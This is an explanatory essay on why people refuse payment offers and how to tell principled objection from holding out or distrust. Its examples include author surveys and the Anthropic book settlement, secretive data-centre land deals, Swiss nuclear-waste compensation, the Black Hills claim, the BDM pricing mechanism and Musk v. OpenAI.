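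The British and Australian results conflict less than they seem to, because the Australian authors were deciding about their own books, while the British authors were mostly describing what a fair system would look like. An author can insist that companies need her permission and intend never to give it, or welcome a collective license for other writers while planning to opt out herself. The organizations also surveyed different kinds of writers, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

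In all of these surveys, an author who would accept $10,000 could say "never" without losing anything, and might enjoy saying it. She might even gain if AI companies read the results and raised their offers. Low answers weren't binding either, so authors who said they would accept less than $100 might ask for more once they had a contract in front of them. The surveys are better evidence of which terms authors care about than of how many would refuse an actual offer.

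### The Anthropic book settlement

Hundreds of thousands of books have since become eligible for real payments. In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for using their books without permission. In 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press article *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

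The payment is about $3,000 per work, which authors often have to share with their publishers. The first installment went out in late November. The novelist Courtney Milan, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026), said it was about $2,200 per work, or roughly 70 percent of the total, with the rest due early in 2027.

Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, or 91.3 percent, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), while 79 percent of Australian authors would refuse any payment. This difference doesn't prove that authors give up their principles when the money is real, because the two payments are for different things.

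Authors who claimed a share of the settlement gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to August 25, 2025, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). They did not agree to future training, and they can still sue over anything Anthropic does later and over what its models produce. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. An author who would never license a book can consistently accept damages from a company that has already taken it, just as someone who would never sell a family ring can accept compensation from a thief.

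Claiming was also the obvious choice for anyone who stayed in the case. An author who neither claimed nor opted out gave up the same legal rights without being paid. Refusing the money would not have changed what Anthropic paid, because the administrators divided it among the works that people did claim.

The 91.3 percent is also a share of works, not authors, and a work counts as claimed if any one of its rightsholders filed. The Authors Guild notes that authors who did nothing still get their share if their publisher claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that rightsholders had claimed only 54 percent of the works eleven days before the deadline. Publishers with many titles may account for much of the later increase.

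#### The people who opted out

Class members who refused the payment had to opt out, which kept their right to sue Anthropic separately. Only 350 opted out, and by July 2026 about a third of them had gone to court. Many of them complained openly about the amount. The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and five other AI companies in December 2025. In their complaint, they called $3,000 "just 2%" of the $150,000 maximum that the law allows for each willfully infringed work, Publishers Weekly reported. They asked for that maximum from each company, or $900,000 per work.

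Whether these authors found the offer too low or were holding out for more, their alternative was a lawsuit, and they must have thought it was worth more than $3,000. Carreyrou's lawyers will keep 35 percent of anything they win. If a court awarded the full $150,000 against Anthropic, an author would keep $97,500, so a 3.1 percent chance of that award would be worth as much as the settlement. If the award were $30,000, the author would keep $19,500 and need a 15 percent chance of winning to match the settlement. The court that approved the settlement noted that the most common award in copyright cases is $750, the ordinary minimum. That leaves less than $500 after legal fees, so an author who expected it should have taken the settlement even if she was certain to win.

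The Authors Guild warned authors that courts rarely grant the maximum. Some authors may therefore have opted out because they were optimistic about the verdict, much as the easy quiz made people optimistic in Lausanne.

Daniel Gilbert, another author who opted out, turned down half of $3,000 and is seeking an award he won't have to share with his publisher. His contract splits any recovery equally if the publisher pursues the claim, but gives him all of it if the publisher declines and he sues at his own expense. He argues that the publisher didn't answer his request in time, so the whole award should be his.

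About 100 authors, estates and publishers filed the largest of the new cases in June 2026, though some of them still need the court's permission to opt out late. They want up to $150,000 per work, which is fifty times the settlement payment, and a court order that permanently bars Anthropic from infringing their rights. Such an order would matter most to an author who never intends to license her books, so some of the plaintiffs may also have wanted a protection that the settlement didn't offer.

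## Refusals because of who pays and what acceptance would mean

An objector can think an offer is large enough but still refuse it because of who is making it. She may doubt that the payer will keep its side of the deal, or think less of the terms because an adversary proposed them. Or she may feel that taking the money would mean forgiving a wrong or admitting that the payer had a right to do what it did.

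### Promises the payer may not keep

Suppose an AI company offers an author $10,000 to train on her novels and promises that nobody will be able to use the model to write books that compete with hers. She expects to lose $1,000 in sales if the company keeps the promise and $30,000 if it doesn't. If *q* is the chance that the company keeps its word, the deal is worth this much to her:

10,000 − [1,000*q* + 30,000(1 − *q*)]

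| Chance that the company keeps its promise | What the $10,000 offer is worth to her | Lowest fee she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $6,100 | $3,900 |
| 70% | $300 | $9,700 |
| 60% | −$2,600 | $12,600 |

An offer that looks generous to an author who trusts the company can be worth almost nothing to one who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company will break its promise. Her doubt raises the lowest payment she would accept, so to others she looks as if she just wants more money.

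Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 North American writers, from professional novelists to poets and writers of fan fiction. Many doubted that any limit on the use of a model would hold. A fantasy novelist would have considered consenting if nobody could use the model to compete with her books, but she thought this impossible to ensure because users would lie about what they were writing. Another writer thought someone might audit the big companies, but not everyone who releases a small model. Several would gladly have contributed to a model that helped people learn to read, but they had no say in who built the models or why.

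The writers also judged technology companies by their record. One said that companies take what they want and apologize when it is too late. Gero and colleagues conclude that writers worry more about the imbalance of power than about the technology itself. The researchers chose participants for variety and did not make them an offer, so the interviews show how writers reason but not how many would refuse.

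A guarantee could help the author in the example. The company might deposit $29,000 with a third party, which would pay her if the company broke its promise. That would cover the whole extra loss, but only if someone noticed the breach. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company will keep its word, and expects half of any breaches to be discovered, the deal is now worth $3,200 to her on average. If she expects only one breach in ten to be discovered, she would still lose $1,440 on average, so she should still refuse. The fantasy novelist was worried that a breach would go unnoticed.

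### A buyer without a name

Tim Grosser, the Kentucky cattle farmer who turned down $10 million for his 250 acres, knew even less about the payer than the writers did. Kainz (2025) reports in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* that three men came to see him and his son in March 2025. One said he represented a Fortune 100 company, but wouldn't name it, explain what it wanted to build or give his own name. He then produced a nondisclosure agreement.

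The agreement would have barred Grosser from discussing the project with anyone else, in return for limited information about its purpose, timeline and size. He would not have learned who the company was, and could discuss its name only after it had announced its involvement. After signing, he still wouldn't have known whether he could trust the buyer.

Someone who sells her land for cash and moves away may not need to trust the buyer much. But the company wanted only about half of the Huddlestons' property, according to Fortune (2026), so the family would have lived next to whatever it built. Delsia Bare told LEX 18 that the buyer's identity mattered to how she would spend the rest of her life, whether she stayed or left.

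Companies say they need secrecy to keep their plans from competitors. The developer wouldn't consider Mason County until local officials signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-265*. Most landowners who received offers agreed to sell despite the secrecy. Tyler McHugh, who runs the county's industrial development authority, told Kainz that 18 of the 20 residents who received offers had signed purchase contracts.

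But a confidentiality clause can itself create an objection, because it stops the seller from telling her neighbors about a project that may affect their water and their power bills. When the Huddlestons backed out of their sale, they also asked to be released from this clause, and Bare explained that the neighbors "didn't want to be sold out." In Tucson, Arizona, where officials had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, a leak revealed plans for a $3.6 billion data center. Council member Nikki Lee blamed much of the distrust on the lack of early engagement and said she had never seen the city so united against anything. The council rejected the project, though residents also objected to its use of water and electricity.

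Grosser's refusal had at least two causes. He told Kainz that he and his son had refused to sign the agreement, and then said he wouldn't sell the farm "for any amount of money." If the men had told him they represented Meta, he might have listened longer, but he probably wouldn't have sold.

### The same terms from an adversary

Some people think less of an offer because the other side made it, even when they know what it contains. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called this reactive devaluation. In 1986, they and their colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or favored the United States. The figure was 80 percent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent among those told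 it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

The pedestrians may have been reasonable. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet weapons than they did and had no reason to propose a plan that would hurt his own country, so his support for the plan was some evidence that it favored the Soviet Union.

*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a second experiment that left less room for this explanation. Many Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in all companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises to them. Under "specific divestment," the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the "deadline" plan, it would wait two years, then sell all its South Africa-linked shares unless the country had made major reforms.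 The researchers told some students that the university was about to adopt one of the plans.

| What the researchers told students | Students who thought specific divestment was the bigger concession |
|---|---|
| Stanford is about to adopt the deadline plan | 85% |
| Stanford is not about to adopt either plan | 69% |
| Stanford is about to adopt specific divestment | 40% |

Both plans came from the same university, and the students knew the terms of each. They still preferred whichever plan they weren't getting. They may have guessed that Stanford had picked the compromise that required it to give up less, or the plan on offer may have lost its appeal because they could now have it.

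*Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011) reports a way to weaken reactive devaluation. Participants who first reflected on a personal value that mattered to them were less inclined to belittle a concession that a professor had offered. The exercise didn't work by improving their opinion of the professor. Reactive devaluation therefore seems to involve more than a judgment about whether the other side is trustworthy, and a guarantee might not eliminate it.

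An author might ask an AI company to limit what its model can produce, get the limit, and then decide that it is worthless. These experiments suggest that she could be sincere, even though she may look as if she is raising her demands to get a better deal. But the participants were rating proposals, not turning down money, and an offer can lose much of its appeal and still be good enough to accept. For example, a landowner who would sell for $2 million should still accept a $10 million offer if her dislike of the company halves its value to her.

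### Paying a village to take nuclear waste

In 1993, the Swiss authorities were considering a site for a nuclear waste repository in the village of Wolfenschiessen. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked 305 people in the area whether they would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8 percent said yes.

The researchers then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident. They varied the amount from 2,500 to 7,500 francs per person per year. At the top rate, a family of four would have received 30,000 francs a year, nearly half the median household income in the sample. Support fell to 24.6 percent, and the size of the payment made no significant difference. When the researchers raised the offer by a third to a half for those who had said no, only one person changed their mind.

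One explanation is that people saw the money as a bribe. Michael O'Hare, a public policy professor quoted in The Dish's *Negotiating With NIMBY* (2013), has caricatured how such offers can sound: "How much do we have to pay you to give your children cancer?" In a related paper with Reiner Eichenberger, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee reported that 83 percent of those who turned down the payment said they could not be bribed. That answer flatters the person giving it, so it can't settle whether this was why they refused.

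Frey and Oberholzer-Gee favored a different explanation, that the money had crowded out a sense of civic duty. Someone might agree to host the waste because the country has to put it somewhere. Once the government offers to pay, she starts to think of hosting it as a transaction, and it looks like a bad one.

These two explanations predict different responses to larger payments. A person who has stopped thinking about duty and started thinking about price would accept a high enough payment, while a person who feels bribed would still refuse. Only one person accepted the improved offer, which fits the bribe explanation better, unless even 10,000 francs a year was far below what people wanted.

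The payment may also have served as a warning. A resident might think parliament wouldn't offer so much for something harmless. Cryder, London, Volpp and Loewenstein (2010) tested this idea in *Informative inducement* by varying what they said medical studies paid. People judged the better-paid studies to be riskier and considered the information about them more carefully, as one of the researchers told St. Louis Public Radio. But higher pay usually attracts more volunteers, so this kind of warning doesn't necessarily outweigh the appeal of the money. Few of the Swiss respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the danger, and bigger payments didn't put more of them off. Still, the offer itself could have alarmed people, whatever the amount.

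*Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* reports a similar pattern in a large randomized experiment in Germany. Offering money to the community had no effect on whether people accepted a new power line, while offering it to them personally made them less willing. The paper leaves open whether the payments crowded out goodwill or warned people of harm. Either kind of payment should warn people, so the difference suggests that they were uneasy about taking the money themselves, though some may have read a personal payment as a sign of danger to their own homes.

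In both countries, many people who objected to a paid project had no firm objection to the project itself. About 80 more of the Swiss respondents would accept the waste without payment than would accept it for thousands of francs. Refusing money for a local project can therefore be a moral reaction to the offer, and people who refused might have agreed if the developer had asked without offering anything.

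The survey probably overstates how often people refuse when the choice is real. In 1994, Wolfenschiessen's voters agreed to host the repository as part of a package that included payments to the village, though the canton's voters later blocked it. In a randomized choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (*Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, 2024) also found that combining payments with a local referendum could overcome opposition. People may find it easier to take money for something they have voted for.

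Trust in whoever runs the site also matters. For *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. Their willingness to accept it depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the repository safely. An annual payment didn't significantly reduce opposition. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested strict federal standards and local control over how the repository operated, which would address the distrust directly.

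### The Black Hills

In the Swiss survey, nobody had yet done anything to the people who turned down the money. But accepting a payment meant to make up for a past wrong can seem to settle the matter.

The United States promised the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, which required three-quarters of adult Sioux men to consent to any sale. After prospectors found gold there, Congress took the land in 1877 without that consent. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, made up of the land's 1877 value of $17.1 million and a century of interest at 5 percent. The Sioux tribes refused the money, even though some of their reservations are among the poorest places in the country. By 2011, it had grown to more than $1 billion in a government account.

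Many Sioux say that the Black Hills were never for sale and that taking the money would turn a theft into a sale. But the tribes could also object to the price, because the award did not reflect the land's rise in value since 1877, and a single gold mine there had produced more than $1 billion in gold.

A bill that Senator Bill Bradley introduced in 1985 helps separate these reasons. It would have returned about 1.3 million acres of federal land to the Sioux and let them keep the award as compensation for the years they had lost the use of the land. Many Sioux leaders supported the bill, which never passed. They were apparently willing to take the same money once accepting it no longer meant selling the land. The land was also worth a great deal, so the bill was a better offer financially, but it was better in a way that fit their stated objection.

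Refusing may not have protected the tribes' legal position. In a 1985 case about the Western Shoshone, the Supreme Court held that the government had paid for land once it put the money in an account for the tribe, even though the tribe had not accepted the money. If the same rule applies to the Black Hills, the Sioux have kept a moral and political claim more than a legal one. Some tribe members also disagree with the refusal, and in 2009 a group of them sued unsuccessfully to have the money paid out.

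### The "comfort women" and the private fund

Before and during the Second World War, the Japanese military forced or deceived women and girls from Korea and many other places into sexual slavery and called them "comfort women." In 1995, Japan set up the Asian Women's Fund, which offered each survivor 2 million yen (roughly $20,000), medical and welfare support, and a letter of apology from the prime minister. The government paid for the medical and welfare support, but the 2 million yen came from private donations, because Japan held that postwar treaties had already settled all legal claims.

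Many survivors in South Korea and Taiwan refused charity from Japanese citizens. They wanted the Japanese state to accept legal responsibility, and they thought that taking the charity would help it avoid doing so.

The payments survivors later accepted support this explanation. In 1998, the South Korean government offered about 31.5 million won (more than $20,000) to survivors who promised not to take the Japanese fund's money. Most of the known survivors accepted, so they did not object to money as such. After that, however, a Korean survivor could refuse the fund and still receive money, so her refusal became weaker evidence of how much she would sacrifice for the principle.

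The fund eventually paid 61 Korean women, many of them in secret because activists and the press condemned those who accepted. Accepting the money doesn't show that they had forgiven Japan. Some were old and poor, and a woman can take money for medical care and still believe that the Japanese state owes her compensation.

In 2015, Japan agreed to pay 1 billion yen from its state budget into a Korean foundation, and its prime minister apologized again. About three-quarters of the 47 survivors then alive accepted around 100 million won each (about $90,000). The change from private to public money may have persuaded some of them, but the payments were also much larger and the women were 20 years older. Others still refused, because Japan continued to deny legal liability and neither government had properly consulted them.

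### When a better guarantee would be enough

Distrust can be just a prediction that the payer may not keep its promise. The author who thinks an AI company has a 60 percent chance of keeping its promise would sign for $13,000, or for $10,000 with a deposit that would reliably pay out. Her refusal isn't principled, because a higher payment would change it. By the same definition, a survivor who would accept compensation from the Japanese state, but no amount of donations from its citizens, is refusing the donations on principle, even though a different kind of payment would satisfy her.

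Cases are harder when the payer's past conduct is both a wrong and a reason to expect another. When a writer says AI companies take books first and apologize later, she may be predicting that they will break their next promise or saying that they have already wronged her. If she is only making a prediction, a guarantee that covers every loss should be enough. If she won't do business with a company that took her book without asking, no guarantee about the future will help, though an apology and payment for the past use might.

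Secrecy raises the same question. If a landowner fears an unknown buyer's plans, she needs to know who the buyer is and what it will build. But if she thinks it is wrong to hide those plans from her neighbors, she would refuse to sign a confidentiality clause even if she knew and liked the company and it accepted a legally binding limit on noise or water use.

Whether writers trust a guarantee also depends on who gives it. Most of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed would trust only other writers to steer the development of language models safely and respectfully. They didn't think governments, publishers or universities had their interests at heart. If one of them refused an offer that a university had guaranteed, an observer might conclude that she objected to AI training on principle, when she might only have distrusted the university.

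## Offers designed to tell the reasons apart

A second offer could show whether the writer who refused the university's guarantee objected to AI training or only to the university. If a writers' organization guaranteed the same deal at the same fee and she accepted, her objection was to the university.

The other explanations can be checked in the same way, by changing one term of the offer and leaving the rest alone. The table shows what an objector with only one reason for refusing would do. (In the third row, escrow means that an independent third party holds money until both sides have kept their promises.)

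| New offer | Holding out | Price too low | Distrust | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price, but credibly final | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Much higher price | Accepts, unless it makes her hope for even more | Accepts | Refuses, unless the extra money covers the risk | Refuses |
| Same price, but from a trusted payer or with escrow | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
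| Same sum, but paid to a charity | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if she thinks the act is wrong; may accept if she objects only to profiting from it |
| A change in what the AI does, but no money | Refuses, or asks for money too | Refuses, unless the change prevents her loss | Refuses, unless she can check that the company made the change | Accepts if the change removes what she objects to |

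The charity offer is most informative when someone accepts it after turning down cash. She evidently didn't think the act itself was wrong, so she may have disliked being paid for it. But if she already gives to that charity every year, she could stop giving and keep her own money, which makes the offer much like cash.

People can also have two reasons for refusing at once, and then no single change to the offer will win them over. If a payer tries one change after another on the same person, that person learns that refusing brings a new offer. It is better to give different versions to different people at random.

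Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of authors accept a publisher's standard offer. In other randomly chosen groups, 45 percent accept when the publisher doubles the fee, 38 percent when a trusted third party guarantees the terms, and 65 percent when the offer includes both changes. Doubling the fee alone raises acceptance by 15 percentage points and the guarantee alone raises it by 8, so at most 23 percent of authors needed only one change. Both changes together raise it by 35 points, so at least 12 percent of authors needed both.

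This method measures how common each reason is in a group, but not why any particular author refused. The publisher would also need more than 500 authors in each group to reliably detect a rise from 30 to 38 percent, and HarperCollins had only several hundred acceptances in total.

Some artists say that the last offer in the table would matter more to them than money. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) analyzed survey answers from 252 practicing artists in the United States. Asked about fair compensation, 22.2 percent wanted no payment as long as nobody used their work for profit, and 9.9 percent rejected every option. Eighteen of the artists thought that AI threatened art workers and that artists should own what it produces, yet would donate their work for training. A company that offered any of these artists a higher fee would be offering something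 they hadn't asked for. But none of them was deciding on a real contract, and an artist who says in a survey that she would give her work to a noncommercial model might hesitate to sign one.

### Drawing the price at random

A payer who wants to know an objector's reservation price can't just ask, because the objector has a reason to name a high figure. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes this reason. The seller names the lowest price she would accept. Someone then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least her minimum, she sells at the drawn price, and otherwise there is no sale. Berns's experiment used dice in this way to set the payments for signing away one's beliefs.

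The minimum an author names decides whether she sells but doesn't affect the randomly drawn price she gets. Suppose she would really accept $4,000, and the price is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10,000. If she says $8,000 and the price drawn is $6,000, she misses a sale that would have left her $2,000 better off. If the price drawn is $9,000, she gets $9,000 whichever figure she named. She therefore gains nothing by overstating her minimum and may miss a sale she wanted.

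| Minimum she states | Chance of a sale | Average price if she sells | Average gain over her true minimum, counting no sale as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 80% | $6,000 | $1,600 |
| $4,000 (the truth) | 60% | $7,000 | $1,800 |
| $8,000 | 20% | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| "Never" | 0% | – | $0 |

Saying $8,000 costs her $800 on average. More generally, if the draw can be anything from zero to *M*, a seller whose true minimum is *r* and who states *s* loses an average of

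(*s* − *r*)² / 2*M*

compared with telling the truth. Because the difference is squared, large exaggerations are expensive and small ones are nearly free. If this author said $4,500, she would lose only $12.50 on average.

The payer has to set a limit on the draw, and this restricts what the procedure can reveal. A company that values the book at $7,000 won't risk having to pay $10,000 for it. If the draw stops at $7,000, an author who wants $7,500 will never sell, and neither will one who wouldn't sell for any amount. The author must also believe that this is her only chance to sell. If she expects another company to offer $6,000 next year, she will honestly refuse to sell for less than that now, even though she would take $4,000 if she expected no other offer.

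Many people don't understand the procedure at first. In 2014, the economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave participants a card that the experimenters would buy back for $2, so the right minimum to state was $2. Most participants stated something else, and many seemed to think they would receive the price they named. In *Failure of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues devised further tests of whether this kind of misunderstanding explains the mistakes.

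*Explaining the BDM* recommends a clearer version, which replaces the stated minimum with a list of simple choices. An author might see twenty lines, from $500 to $10,000, and mark on each whether she would sell at that price. The experimenter then picks one line at random and carries out her choice. She gains nothing by marking "no" at $6,000 if she would rather have the money, and she loses a sale she wanted if that line is picked.

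#### Why distrust remains

The procedure gives an author a reason to state her true minimum, but that minimum includes whatever she would charge for the risk that the company will break its promises. In the earlier example of a company that promised to limit its model, the author's honest answer would be $1,000 if she trusted the company completely but $12,600 if she thought it had a 60 percent chance of keeping its word. Someone who saw only the $12,600 might conclude that she valued her work highly or had a strong moral objection.

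To measure the distrust, a researcher could ask an objector for the lowest payment she would accept under the ordinary contract and under one with a full guarantee, then pick one of the two contracts at random to carry out. The difference between her answers is what the guarantee is worth to her. She also has to trust the draw, so it would help to roll dice in front of her.

*Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) describes two experiments that used versions of the procedure with 2,500 American users of the social network X. The researchers asked participants in most groups whether they would sell an archive of their X data for as little as 25 cents, and those who said yes then named their minimum price. Control groups were asked to donate the archive instead. In the first experiment, where the buyers were university researchers,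 67 percent of all participants were willing to share their data. The rest chose their reasons for refusing from a list. Sixty percent of them wanted to know who would use the data, 58 percent wanted to understand the purpose of the study, and 45 percent weren't sure what their archive contained.

These answers suggest that many people refused because they knew too little about the buyer. In the second experiment, however, people were only 5.5 percentage points less willing to sell to small and medium-sized companies than to university researchers, a gap that chance could explain (*p* = 0.09). A tool that removed sensitive information before the data left their computers had no significant effect either.

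The results are compatible if people wanted to know exactly who the buyer was. Participants learned the type of buyer but not its name. Being told "a private company" probably does little for someone who wants to know which one, as with the HarperCollins authors before Microsoft's name came out. Nobody in these experiments handed over any data, since Alizadeh and Gilardi told participants at the end that they wouldn't collect it. The prices were also so low that the results may not carry over to a novel or a farm.

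### Who is watching, and how the question is put

Even a well-designed price list can give misleading answers when other people will see them. In the experiment by Bénabou and colleagues on life-saving donations, an audience raised refusals of €100 much more with a price list than with a single offer. Refusals were 10.5 percentage points more common with the single offer in private, but 9.4 points more common with the list in public.

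Their explanation depends on how much it costs to imitate a more generous person under each method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob would take any sum above €60 instead of the donation, Alice would take only sums above €150, and Bob wants people to think he is as generous as Alice. If Bob gets a single offer of €65, he can act like Alice by refusing it, which costs him €5. On a list that runs from zero to €200, he would have to refuse every sum up to €150, which costs him about €20 on average by the formula above.

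If looking like Alice is worth €10 to Bob, he refuses the single offer of €65 but answers the list honestly. If it is worth €30, he fakes his answers on the list and turns down €100 there, but he would accept a single offer of €100 because refusing it would cost him €40. A price list therefore discourages exaggeration among people who care a little about their image, but gives people who care a lot a cheap way to exaggerate.

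The evidence for the reversal is moderate. The differences between the two methods fall just short of statistical significance, both in private (*p* = 0.065) and in public (*p* = 0.070). The evidence is stronger that an audience affects choices on the list more than choices on the single offer. Bénabou and colleagues also had 366 other people choose between money and a €35 voucher for university merchandise such as sweatshirts. Image shouldn't matter in that choice, and the two methods gave similar results. When the alternative was €10, 29.8 percent chose the voucher on the list and 25.3 percent chose it in the single offer.

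The voucher version also shows why a row of identical answers is weak evidence of principle. Twenty-four percent of the people with the voucher list never switched from the voucher to the money as the price rose, compared with 28 percent in the private version of the life-saving choice. Some of that 28 percent may have thought it wrong to take any amount of money instead of saving a life, but hardly anyone objects on principle to taking money instead of a sweatshirt. A person can give the same answer on every line because the list doesn't reach the price at which they would switch.

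To keep choices private, Bénabou and colleagues had a participant who didn't know what anyone had chosen hand out the payments in sealed envelopes, so even the experimenters couldn't connect a choice with a name. An authors' guild could similarly collect its members' minimum prices and pass on only the totals. Even then, members might still name a high price because they want to think well of themselves.

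### Asking people why they refused

A payer can also ask people why they refused. Economists do this in contingent valuation surveys, which try to value things that have no market price, such as the survival of a rare bird. They usually ask what people would pay, not what they would accept. Someone who answers "nothing" may not care about the bird, may be unable to afford a contribution, or may care a great deal but object to the question. Researchers ask a follow-up question to separate protest responses, such as the last one, from true valuations of zero.

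In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 respondents didn't want to contribute to a conservation fund. The researchers counted those who couldn't afford it (37 percent of the 353) and those who already gave to another cause (32 percent) as true zeros. They counted another 11 percent, who said they wouldn't donate to any fund of this kind, as protests. But a person might say they wouldn't donate to any such fund because they think the government should pay, or because they would rather keep their money.

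Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, collected 254 samples from 157 studies. The protest rate averaged just under 18 percent and ranged from zero to 59 percent, according to *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea*. More people protested when the proposed payment was an entrance fee. Meyerhoff and Liebe also found that most studies didn't adequately report how they had identified and handled protest responses.

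The protest rate depends heavily on how protest is defined. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 meat eaters in Germany how much more they would pay for better treatment of farm animals. One question was about the price of six eggs if farms stopped killing male chicks. Unlike most researchers, they asked for reasons from people who offered to pay as well as from those who didn't. The protest rate was 8.7 percent of the sample when it included only people who offered nothing and gave a protest reason, and 32.3 percent when it included everyone who gave such a reason. Most people in the larger group objected to something about the question but still named a price.

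Most of these protests weren't clearly moral either. Among people who met the narrower definition, 21 percent chose the answer that animal welfare is a moral question that money can't regulate. Another 13 percent thought the government should deal with it, and 10 percent found the question too difficult or wanted more information. Both groups of protesters scored slightly lower than other respondents on a scale of environmental concern, whereas one would expect them to score higher if they were simply the people who cared most.

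Researchers also disagree about what to do with protest responses. They usually delete them because the responses don't reveal how much the person values the thing. Frey and Pirscher object that this removes people who have something in common, so the remaining sample no longer represents the public. Including protesters has raised the estimated value by 46 percent in one study and lowered it in others.

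The choice would matter even more for AI licensing. A researcher who deleted the "no amount" answers about office software from the Draft2Digital survey would be reporting a price that applied to only half of the authors. But treating all of those answers as principled would also be wrong, because many came from authors who mainly distrusted AI companies.

It would be more useful to sort the answers by what might change them and then make the corresponding offer. An author who says she doesn't trust the company could be offered the same fee with a guarantee, and one who objects to machine-written novels could be offered a contract that rules them out. If either author still refuses, she probably had another reason or didn't find the remedy convincing. The follow-up question then helps choose the next offer, and her response to that offer is better evidence of her reasons than her answer to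 the question.

### Accepting a heavier burden

Governments that draft soldiers have long had to judge whether objectors are sincere, since anyone who wants to avoid the army can say that killing is against their conscience. One solution is to excuse conscientious objectors from military service but require civilian work that is at least as burdensome. A person who only wants an easier life should then prefer the army.

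Switzerland began to rely on this test in 2009, when it stopped requiring applicants to explain their moral objection at a hearing. Instead, it treated them as sincere if they were willing to do civilian service for one and a half times as long as military service. The number of people admitted roughly quadrupled in a year. Some of them had probably been sincere but had dreaded the hearing. Others may have preferred working in a care home to living in a barracks, even for longer. Someone who finds a day in the barracks twice as unpleasant as a day in the care home would find 300 days of care work easier than 200 days of military service.

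A longer term of service screens out more of these people, but it also punishes sincere objectors. France once required objectors to serve 24 months when soldiers served 12, and argued that this was the only way to test whether they were serious. In 1999, the United Nations Human Rights Committee rejected that argument in the case of Frédéric Foin and found that the rule discriminated against objectors.

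The test is also unfair to the poor. During the Second World War, about 12,000 American objectors did civilian work such as forestry and nursing in mental hospitals. They received no wages, and the government paid nothing to support their families. A man with children and no savings might hold the same belief as strongly as a man with savings or wealthy parents, but be unable to afford to act on it.

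In a dispute over AI training, an author might offer to sign a binding promise never to license her books to any AI company. Like the easement on Mervin Raudabaugh's farms, such a promise would deter people who were holding out for a higher price or who distrusted only one company. But an author with a large income would hardly notice the lost money, while one who earns $20,000 a year might need it after a bad year, so an observer learns very little about the poorer author's principles if she declines to sign.

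The burden could depend on income, as fines do in some countries. If each author gave up 5 percent of a year's income, one who earns $20,000 would lose $1,000 and one who earns $500,000 would lose $25,000. This would be fairer but still not equal, since the first author might need the $1,000 for rent.

### Giving up the money: *Musk v. OpenAI*

An objector can also try to prove that they aren't after money by giving the proceeds away. Elon Musk took this approach in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, alleging that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He called the case a "textbook tale of altruism versus greed," according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, which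 says he sought $150 billion in damages. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) gives the figure as up to $134 billion.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and not to him. This is good evidence that he didn't sue to collect the damages.

It is much weaker evidence that Musk sued on principle, because he could have gained in other ways. He founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, and CBS News reports that a win could have forced OpenAI to change its corporate structure and disrupted its plan to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time, so damages of $150 billion would have equaled more than a sixth of its value. If, to use invented numbers, the disruption had shifted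 just 1 percent of OpenAI's value to xAI and Musk owned half of xAI, he would have gained more than $4 billion, over a hundred times what he had donated.

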